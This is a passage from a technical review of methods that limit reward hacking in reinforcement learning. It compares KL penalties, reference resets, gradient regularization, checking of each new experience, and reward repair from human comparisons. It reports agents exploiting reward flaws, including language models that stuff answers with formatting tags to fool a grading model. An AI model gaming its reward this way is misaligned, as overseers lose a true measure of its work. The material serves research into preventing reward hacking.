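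The rule works well in the earlier three-action example, where r is 0.57 and λ is about 0.27. The best policy under that penalty plays skilfully 95 percent of the time and exploits 4.6 percent of the time, for a mean true reward of 1.68. With any KL penalty, the mean true reward never rose above about 1.11.

The correlation r is hard to measure because the two rewards in that example differ only on the exploit, which the demonstrators hit once in a thousand attempts. A sample of 500 attempts has a 61 percent chance of containing no exploit. If it contains none, the engineer would find a perfect correlation, and the rule would set the penalty to zero.

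Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that ORPO's results rely on a coefficient chosen with the true reward, which is infeasible when the designer doesn't have it. Their method assumes only that the true reward has correlation r with the proxy, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits. With g defined as before, this amounts to maximizing

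r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

If the agent makes each state-action pair more or less common in proportion to how far that pair's proxy reward is above or below average, χ² equals g², and the subtraction inside the last root makes the penalty zero. This is safe under the assumption, because any reward with correlation r must then rise by r · g standard deviations. Other departures are penalized more heavily than under ORPO when the correlation is weak. The weight on the penalty, relative to the gain in proxy reward, is √(1 − r²)/r, which is 3.2 at r = 0.3, compared with 0.95 under Laidlaw's rule.

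Liu and colleagues report that their agents had better worst-case returns than ORPO's, but only competitive true rewards. They also scored the traffic and pandemic agents on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. Over a wide range of correlations, their agents scored higher on average and their scores varied less. The method therefore mainly protects against poor performance on the various true rewards the designer might have intended, and does less to raise the particular true reward in each test.

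The method still needs a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This avoids using the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r yet. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen r, the guarantee doesn't apply.

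They also found that ORPO's discriminator received too few training updates to recognize some states that the reference never visits, so the agent visited them without receiving the full penalty. More updates reduced these visits and improved ORPO's worst-case results. The strength of an occupancy penalty therefore depends on the discriminator as well as λ.

### When a suitable strength exists at all

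Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether any coefficient would make an agent prefer honest improvement to both the reference and the exploit. They compared three policies in each of four grid worlds:

- The frozen policy trained in a safe version of the task, where the exploit is impossible, and then stopped learning. It serves as the reference.
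- The oracle policy trained on the true reward.
- The hacking policy trained on the proxy reward.

Call their proxy returns J_F, J_O and J_H, and let D_O and D_H be the divergences of the oracle and hacking policies from the frozen one. A policy's score is its proxy return minus λ times its divergence. The frozen policy has no divergence, so the oracle beats it when J_O − λD_O > J_F, which gives

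λ < (J_O − J_F) / D_O

The oracle beats the hacking policy when J_O − λD_O > J_H − λD_H, or λ(D_H − D_O) > J_H − J_O. In the usual case, the exploit earns more proxy reward and lies further from the reference, so D_H − D_O is positive and dividing by it gives

λ > (J_H − J_O) / (D_H − D_O)

A suitable λ must lie between these two values. The appendix appears to give the second condition as λ < (J_H − J_O)/(D_H − D_O), probably because two of its cases were merged. When D_H is greater than D_O, the sign should be > instead. The published results probably used the correct sign, because they contain many zeros, and with < a very small λ would usually pass.

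Suppose the frozen policy earns 10, the oracle earns 14 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy earns 20 at a divergence of 8. Any λ between 1 and 2 allows the improvement and blocks the exploit. If the exploit earned 32 instead, λ would have to be above 3 to block it and below 2 to allow the improvement, so no value would work. No value would work either if the exploit still earned 20 but at a divergence of only 3.

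These conditions reduce to a simple comparison. When the exploit earns more than the oracle, and the oracle more than the reference, a suitable λ exists only if

(J_O − J_F) / D_O > (J_H − J_F) / D_H

A single constraint strength λ can allow real improvement and still block an exploit only if the improvement gains more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the exploit does. If an exploit gains a lot of proxy reward while staying close to ordinary behaviour, no value of λ achieves both.

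Opryshko and colleagues trained ten sets of policies per grid world, each from a different random seed, and counted how often a suitable λ existed. Since occupancy divergences can be infinite for policies without randomness, they added randomness in two ways. "Soft" policies chose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, and the others took a random action 5 percent of the time.

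| Policies and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random, √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The size of the exploit's reward may explain the two extremes. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, which earn 1 point per step each, but it can flip a switch that raises the reward for rocks from −1 to 10. In Absent Supervisor, the agent can cut through a forbidden cell when nobody is watching, which saves only a few steps.

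The percentages depend heavily on how the researchers added randomness, so they are a rough guide at best. The researchers also allowed a different λ for each seed, whereas an engineer has to choose one value before training. All four tasks are small grid worlds, and the reference is a pretrained program instead of human demonstrators, whose behaviour would be more varied.

Training could also produce a policy other than the three compared here. Even with a suitable λ, it might find one that scores higher and exploits the reward in another way. If no suitable λ exists, a penalized agent might still improve on the reference without reaching the oracle's level, as happened in the pandemic task.

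The tomato results show how much the choice of reference policy matters. Laidlaw's penalties worked very well in a version of the tomato world, while Opryshko and colleagues found a suitable λ there for at most 30 percent of seeds. Laidlaw's reference was a policy trained on the true reward that took a random action 10 percent of the time. Legitimate improvement mostly meant removing those random actions, which requires little divergence from the reference. The frozen policy that Opryshko and colleagues used had learned in a different version of the environment and probably had to change more to improve.

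### Checking each new experience instead

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that doesn't limit the agent's distance from a reference. Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL) decides whether the agent should learn from each new experience, meaning a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent keeps a critic and also a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each state and action. When an observed reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the program does the following:

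1. It makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates, usually several thousand. One copy learns from the stored experience plus the new item, and the other from the stored experience alone.
2. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the original agent's reward model and critic, which it holds fixed.
3. It stores the new item if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. Otherwise it discards the item and restarts the episode.

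In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but a cell at the bottom gives 5 points whenever the agent presses it. The exploit is to press that cell repeatedly, which moves the box down. When the agent first receives the 5 points, its reward model has not yet been trained on them. The copy that trains on the event presses the cell again, and the old reward model gives this behavior a low score because the box is moving the wrong way. The program therefore discards the experience before the agent can learn to value it.

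This timing is the main difference from a Q-filter, which relies on a critic that has already learned how much reward the exploit yields. Opryshko and colleagues tested a version that compared the agent before and after each update, and it didn't reliably prevent hacking. By the time the policy changed, the critic and reward model already gave the exploit higher scores.

Agents trained with MCVL avoided the exploits in all four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks, and their true rewards were comparable to those of agents trained on the true reward. The robot tasks had artificial faults, such as a hidden spot that gave 50 points if the arm stayed there for 15 steps. The frozen policy did much worse on these tasks, so MCVL's agents had improved on their starting point. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

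Opryshko and colleagues got almost as good results with a simpler method, freezing the reward model after pretraining and letting the agent learn from every experience. This agent matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but in Absent Supervisor, 9 of its 10 runs did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. Much of the protection thus comes from learning a good reward model before the agent meets the exploit, and the check matters most when that model has errors.

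Both methods need starting data that contain no exploits. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected these data in the safe versions of the tasks. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they almost never triggered the faults. Without pretraining in Box Moving, MCVL hacked the reward just as the ordinary agent did. Opryshko and colleagues suggest human demonstrations as another source, which would teach the agent what to value without tying it to the demonstrators' actions. The demonstrations would have to be free of exploits and recorded with rewards.

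In this version of the tomato task, the bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, so MCVL also needed a model of the environment that tracked which ones really were. In Absent Supervisor, drawing ten supervisors instead of one made the check less reliable, although nothing else about the task changed.

The check can also reject legitimate improvements. If a better technique earns a reward the agent has never seen but gives up some reward it already expects, the technique looks like a loss under the old estimates. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that occasional rejections like this explain why one of their robots, a running cheetah, scored slightly below the agent trained on the true reward.

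MCVL gives no protection when the agent's estimates already favour the exploit. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of following the track. The designers had deliberately rewarded boosts, so a reward model could learn to value them even from races that follow the track. A copy of the agent that circles would then score higher than one that finishes the race, and MCVL would let the agent learn to circle.

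## Moving the reference policy or repairing the reward instead

When no single constraint strength β both allows improvement and blocks an exploit, an engineer can keep β fixed and move the reference policy, or correct the reward so that the agent has less to exploit. Most of the evidence on moving the reference policy comes from language models and image generators, while much of the evidence on correcting the reward comes from the same simulators that Laidlaw's team used to test penalties.

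### How a reference reset works

Training with reference resets repeats three steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the current policy and use it as the reference.
2. Train the agent for a set number of updates on the proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference.
3. Return to step 1, which brings the penalty back to zero.

In each round the agent pays only for the distance it has moved since the last reset. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what this does over several rounds. If π₀ is the original reference, the best policy in the first round is

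π₁(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/β)

The second round measures distance from π₁, so its best policy multiplies π₁ by the same factor:

π₂(a) ∝ π₁(a) · exp(R(a)/β) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(2R(a)/β)

After i rounds, which take i − 1 resets, the factor is exp(iR(a)/β). A single penalty towards the original reference with coefficient β/i gives exactly the same policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derive this result for language models in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. By this argument, resetting the reference is a form of annealing, because the effective coefficient falls from β to β/2, β/3 and so on, approaching zero as the rounds continue.

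The earlier example with ordinary stacking, skilled stacking and an exploit shows the effect. With β held at 2, four rounds give these policies:

| Round | Equivalent single β | Exploit | Mean true reward | KL from current reference | KL from demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.7% | 1.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5% | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 23.0% | −0.13 | 0.23 | 1.21 |
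| 4 | 0.5 | 64.5% | −2.71 | 0.40 | 3.95 |

The last two columns matter for monitoring such a run. By the fourth round the agent mostly exploits, yet the penalized divergence is only 0.40 because the reference has moved almost as far as the agent has. The agent's divergence from the demonstrators is ten times larger. An engineer who resets the reference should keep a copy of the original and track the agent's divergence from it too.

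### Resets against schedules

The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum. Real training stops short of the optimum and may take a different path toward it, so resets and schedules could still differ in practice. Ackermann and colleagues compared them on a task of summarizing Reddit posts.

Their language models first learned from human-written summaries, so the starting policy imitated human demonstrators. A large existing reward model, called the gold model, stood in for the true reward. It compared 278,496 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a proxy reward model on its choices. They then trained the language models on the proxy with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several answers to each prompt and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. The table shows how often the gold model scored the trained model's summary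 above a reference summary. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

Resets helped three of the four models a great deal but did not help Qwen 1.5B. The small Pythia model with resets beat the larger one with a fixed reference.

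Resets seem to do more than weaken the penalty. On Pythia 1B, they outperformed every fixed β that Ackermann and colleagues tried. The researchers also tested a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in round i, which gave it the same optimum as resets in each round. The schedule clearly beat a fixed β but did not do as well as resets.

Ackermann and colleagues also compared a run that used β = 0.3 with resets every 200 updates to one that used β = 0.06 without resets. By the formula, the two should have the same optimum after five rounds, or 1,000 updates. At 1,200 updates, their proxy rewards were roughly similar, as the formula suggests, but the true (gold) reward was much higher with resets. The formula can't account for this difference because, under it, two policies with the same reweighting are identical.

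### Flat and sharp optima

Ackermann's team bases its explanation on the shape of the reward around the trained policy. A small change to the network causes a large drop in proxy reward at a sharp optimum but makes little difference at a flat one. The researchers argue that exploits often sit at sharp optima. For instance, a wrong answer may fool a judge in one peculiar layout but not in a normal one. If answers that mean nearly the same thing deserve nearly the same true reward, a proxy that scores them very differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

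To check this, they trained Pythia 1B with resets and measured the gradient norm, which is how strongly the reward pushes on the network's parameters. In each round the norm jumped while the reward was climbing, then fell once the reward levelled off. The sharpness of the optimum and the proxy's error in predicting the gold model's preferences fell with it. On this account, a reset made late in a round ties the agent to a region where the proxy is fairly accurate, whereas the β/i schedule keeps pulling it towards the original policy. Longer rounds generally gave better results, which fits the explanation, but rounds of 400 updates took too much compute, so the researchers settled on 200.

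The supporting proof covers only policies that add random noise to a continuous action, such as a movement, whereas language models choose among separate words. It also assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar actions, which Ackermann and colleagues concede is debatable for mathematics, where only one answer is right.

More importantly for demonstration constraints, the argument applies only to exploits on sharp peaks. The wall-sensor trick from the previous cases required a precise movement, so a preference for flat optima might well discourage it. Turning a Lego block upside down takes less precision, because a block that lands slightly off-centre or rotated still has its bottom face in the air and earns the reward. Ackermann and colleagues warn that seeking flat optima could even favour a flat exploit, in which case a falling gradient norm would be a false sign of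 safety. They did not see this happen in their experiments.

### A reference that follows too closely

Image generators provide a clear case in which a moving reference went badly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained an image model to draw legible text within a scene. The proxy reward was the accuracy with which a text-recognition program could read the result. Their reference was a running average of the model's own past parameters:

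θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

Here θ stands for the current parameters. The reference follows them slowly when η is close to 1 and more quickly when η is smaller. In their comparison, the fast reference gave faster progress on the reward, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which the program could read but which no longer showed the requested scenes.

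The evidence is one set of training curves and sample images. It is consistent with the flat-optima explanation, since a reference that follows every update moves before the agent can settle, but also with the simpler explanation that the effective penalty had decayed too far.

Zhu and colleagues made the reference move more slowly and added a second penalty for moving away from the fixed original model. They multiply the second penalty's strength by the image's raw reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an image with a reward of 0.2 gets a fifth of the full penalty and a perfect one gets all of it. The progress triggers and Q-filters described earlier do the opposite and loosen the constraint as the score rises. Zhu and colleagues reason that a poor image needs room to change, while further gains on an image that already scores well would come mainly from exploiting flaws in the reward. The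 adaptive penalty sped up training compared with a constant one, with little loss of image quality.

The same paper compares several training methods on the text reward and on ImageReward, a separate model of human preferences that played no part in the training:

| Training | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Flow-GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO, with KL penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 |
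| DiffusionNFT, moving reference | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Zhu's method, slow reference and fixed anchor | 0.92 | 0.87 |

Adding a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO, an image-training version of GRPO, lowered text accuracy by one point, but the preference score rose instead of falling. DiffusionNFT reached the highest text accuracy, so an engineer looking only at the proxy reward would have picked it, even though its preference score was by far the lowest. These methods differ in more than their references, so the table can't isolate the effect of moving the reference.

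### Training without any reference

If flat optima are what protects the agent, training can look for them directly and drop the reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues do this with gradient regularization, which maximizes

J − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the mean proxy reward, ‖∇J‖ is the gradient norm and γ sets the strength of the charge. Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would be expensive, so the program approximates it:

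1. It computes the ordinary training gradient, g₁.
2. It shifts the network by a tiny amount ε in the direction that makes the reward slightly worse, and computes the gradient there, g₂.
3. It restores the network and updates it with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε were both 0.001, so the update reduces to g₂, apart from limits on its size. The network therefore learns from the gradient at nearby parameters that perform slightly worse, which steers it away from peaks surrounded by poor performance. The extra calculation lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small addition to the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

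Ackermann's team compared this with the other options on a set of general instructions called AlpacaFarm. A commercial model, GPT-4.1 Nano, supplied the preferences for training the proxy and also judged the final answers. The table gives win rates against reference answers:

| Training | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
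| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did best at every size. Resets lost the advantage they had shown on summaries, and for two of the three models they did worse than a fixed reference.

The accuracy of the reward model may be part of the reason. The researchers repeated the procedure for the 1.5B model twice more, training new starting policies and new reward models. With the most accurate reward model, resets reached 42.4 percent and a fixed reference 38.5 percent. In the other two runs, resets did slightly worse than the fixed reference, at 27.1 against 27.6 percent and 22.3 against 25.1 percent. Three runs are too few to establish a pattern, but these results are what one would expect if each reset gives the agent more freedom to follow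 the reward model, which helps more when the reward model is accurate.

#### The cost of no constraint

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One used a fixed rule to check the final answer. The other asked a 1.5B language model to grade each answer from 1 to 5, with the correct solution in front of it. Both added points for following the requested format. The table shows the percentage of test problems the trained models actually solved:

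| Training | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, rule | 0.5B, judge | 1.5B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When trained with a judge and no constraint, the larger model fell from 37.5 percent to 1.9 percent. Unconstrained models learned to fill their answers with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, which caused the judge to wrongly give high grades. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and the model still improved by 18 points.

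With the rule, the penalty did not help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points. The smaller model started at 3 percent, so the penalty kept it near a starting policy that almost always failed. A rule that compares the answer with the solution is also much harder to exploit than a small language model.

The comparison somewhat favours gradient regularization. The researchers reused a KL coefficient from other experiments without tuning it for mathematics, but tried two learning rates for gradient regularization and kept the better one. Only the smaller model's results are averaged over several training runs. None of this is likely to explain the drop to 1.9 percent.

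Rule-checked rewards have a subtler weakness. Even when the model doesn't trick the rules, training can concentrate on the parts of the reward that are easiest to earn, as happened in the GSM8K and MATH experiments. On GSM8K, a correct answer earned up to 2 points and following the formatting rules earned up to 3. The small model followed the format more closely but solved fewer problems without regularization than with gradient regularization. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the unregularized model's accuracy on the hardest group rose from 11.7 to 15.2 percent in the first 250 updates, then fell to 14.3 percent by update 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest group kept rising slightly. With gradient regularization, accuracy improved on both groups.

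### Which training recipes kept the penalty

Developers of large language models have made different choices about the KL penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the 2025 recipes for GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped it for tasks that a rule can check, to let the model move further from its starting point. Kimi K2 (2025) kept it to make training more stable. *ProRL* (2025), from which Ackermann and colleagues took the idea of resets, kept a penalty but reset the reference policy whenever the reward stopped improving, explaining that the penalty would otherwise grow until it outweighed the reward.

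Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *KDRL*, also removed the usual penalty from GRPO, following earlier work on reasoning models. They then added a different one, towards a stronger teacher model. Their student had 1.5 billion parameters, and the teacher had 7 billion and had already gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The penalty averages over the student's own answers, and its coefficient at each training step is

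β = max(0.005 − 0.00005 · step, 0.001)

The coefficient falls in a straight line for 80 steps, then stays at a fifth of its starting value for the remaining 200. It never reaches zero. Average scores on six sets of mathematics problems were as follows:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before this training | 51.4 |
| GRPO, no teacher | 54.6 |
| Teacher imitation, no task reward | 56.1 |
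| Both, constant β of 0.002 | 56.8 |
| Both, β falling from 0.005 to 0.001 | 57.2 |
| Teacher | 72.5 |

The falling coefficient did best, but it beat a constant one by only 0.4 points and did worse on one of the six sets. Keeping β at 0.005 throughout worked poorly because answers grew so long that the program cut many of them off before they finished. The experiment supports a gradual shift from imitation to reward, but it doesn't test what happens after an agent surpasses its demonstrator, because the student finished 15 points below its teacher.

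The same researchers tried removing the teacher penalty from answers that earned the reward and keeping it on the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same, and answers became more than 10 percent shorter. This works much like a Q-filter, but it uses the result of the attempt instead of the critic's estimate, so an answer the checker wrongly accepts also avoids the penalty.

### Repairing the reward with human comparisons

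All the methods so far leave the proxy reward as it is. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, argue that when the reference policy is poor, no penalty strength is likely to give nearly optimal results. A strong penalty holds the agent near a bad policy, and a weak one lets it exploit the reward. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), corrects the reward by adding a learned term g to it:

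1. Train the agent on the current reward, which at first is the engineer's proxy.
2. Record attempts by the agent and attempts by the reference policy, and pair them up.
3. Ask a person which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Train a network to supply the correction g, using all the answers so far, and return to step 1 with the proxy plus g as the reward.

The reference policy here is only something to compare against. The agent pays no penalty for departing from it.

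When the proxy ranks two attempts differently from the person, the ranking can be corrected in two ways. Suppose, as in the discussion of Q-filters, that the proxy gives 14 to an attempt that turns the block over and 10 to one that stacks it as the demonstrators did, but the person prefers the stack. Subtracting more than 4 points from the first score or adding more than 4 to the second would put the attempts in the right order.

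PBRR favours taking points away. Besides the usual loss for predicting preferences wrongly, its training includes two extra charges:

- For pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, it charges for any correction to either attempt.
- For pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, it charges only for correcting the attempt the person preferred.

This choice keeps the reference policy from limiting how well the agent can perform. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the two penalties, the corrected reward overvalued the reference policy's mediocre actions, and performance fell and became less stable. The penalties fade over successive rounds, so the method can still add reward where the proxy's was too low.

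Unlike a Q-filter, a person can also distinguish the turned block from a steadier grip. If the agent scores 14 through a steadier grip, the person prefers the agent's attempt. The proxy was right in this case, so the correction stays near zero.

#### Results against constrained training

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran their tests in four of Laidlaw's environments: traffic, pandemic rules, insulin and tomatoes. They made the tomato task harder by rearranging the grid, and trained its reference policy on a layout with only some of the tomatoes. For constrained training, they used the best-performing divergence from those Laidlaw's team had proposed, which include the occupancy penalties described earlier.

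PBRR's agents ended up better than the reference policy in all four environments and also outperformed the agents with constrained training. The second comparison is uneven because constrained training used no human feedback, so the researchers also compared PBRR with methods that did. Some of these learned a whole reward from scratch, some learned a correction without PBRR's extra penalties, and some combined feedback with a penalty for leaving the reference. After two rounds of corrections, PBRR was well ahead of all of them except in traffic, where it matched a method that learned from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in every environment. It still did so when the reference policy was randomly initialized, which suggests that the contrast between the two sets of attempts matters more than the quality of the reference.

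PBRR needed substantially fewer comparisons than methods that learned the reward from scratch, but it still needed many. The researchers simulated all the judgments from the true reward, with some random errors, because paying experts for that many would have been prohibitively expensive. Each judgment also compares two complete attempts, which in the insulin task last 5,760 steps each. A person comparing them might miss what matters or be fooled, as people were when they rewarded a robot hand for seeming to grasp an object.

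Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy. The proof requires error-free answers about every possible pair of attempts by the two policies, which no real project could collect. The guarantee is also weak when the reference policy is poor, because the agent is only guaranteed to do at least as well as that policy.

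A repaired reward can still contain exploits that have not yet appeared in any comparison. When the researchers trained agents for longer on the final corrected rewards, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually got worse in the insulin task. After the extra training, the insulin agent was behaving in ways that the correction's training data didn't cover, and fixing that would take another round of comparisons.
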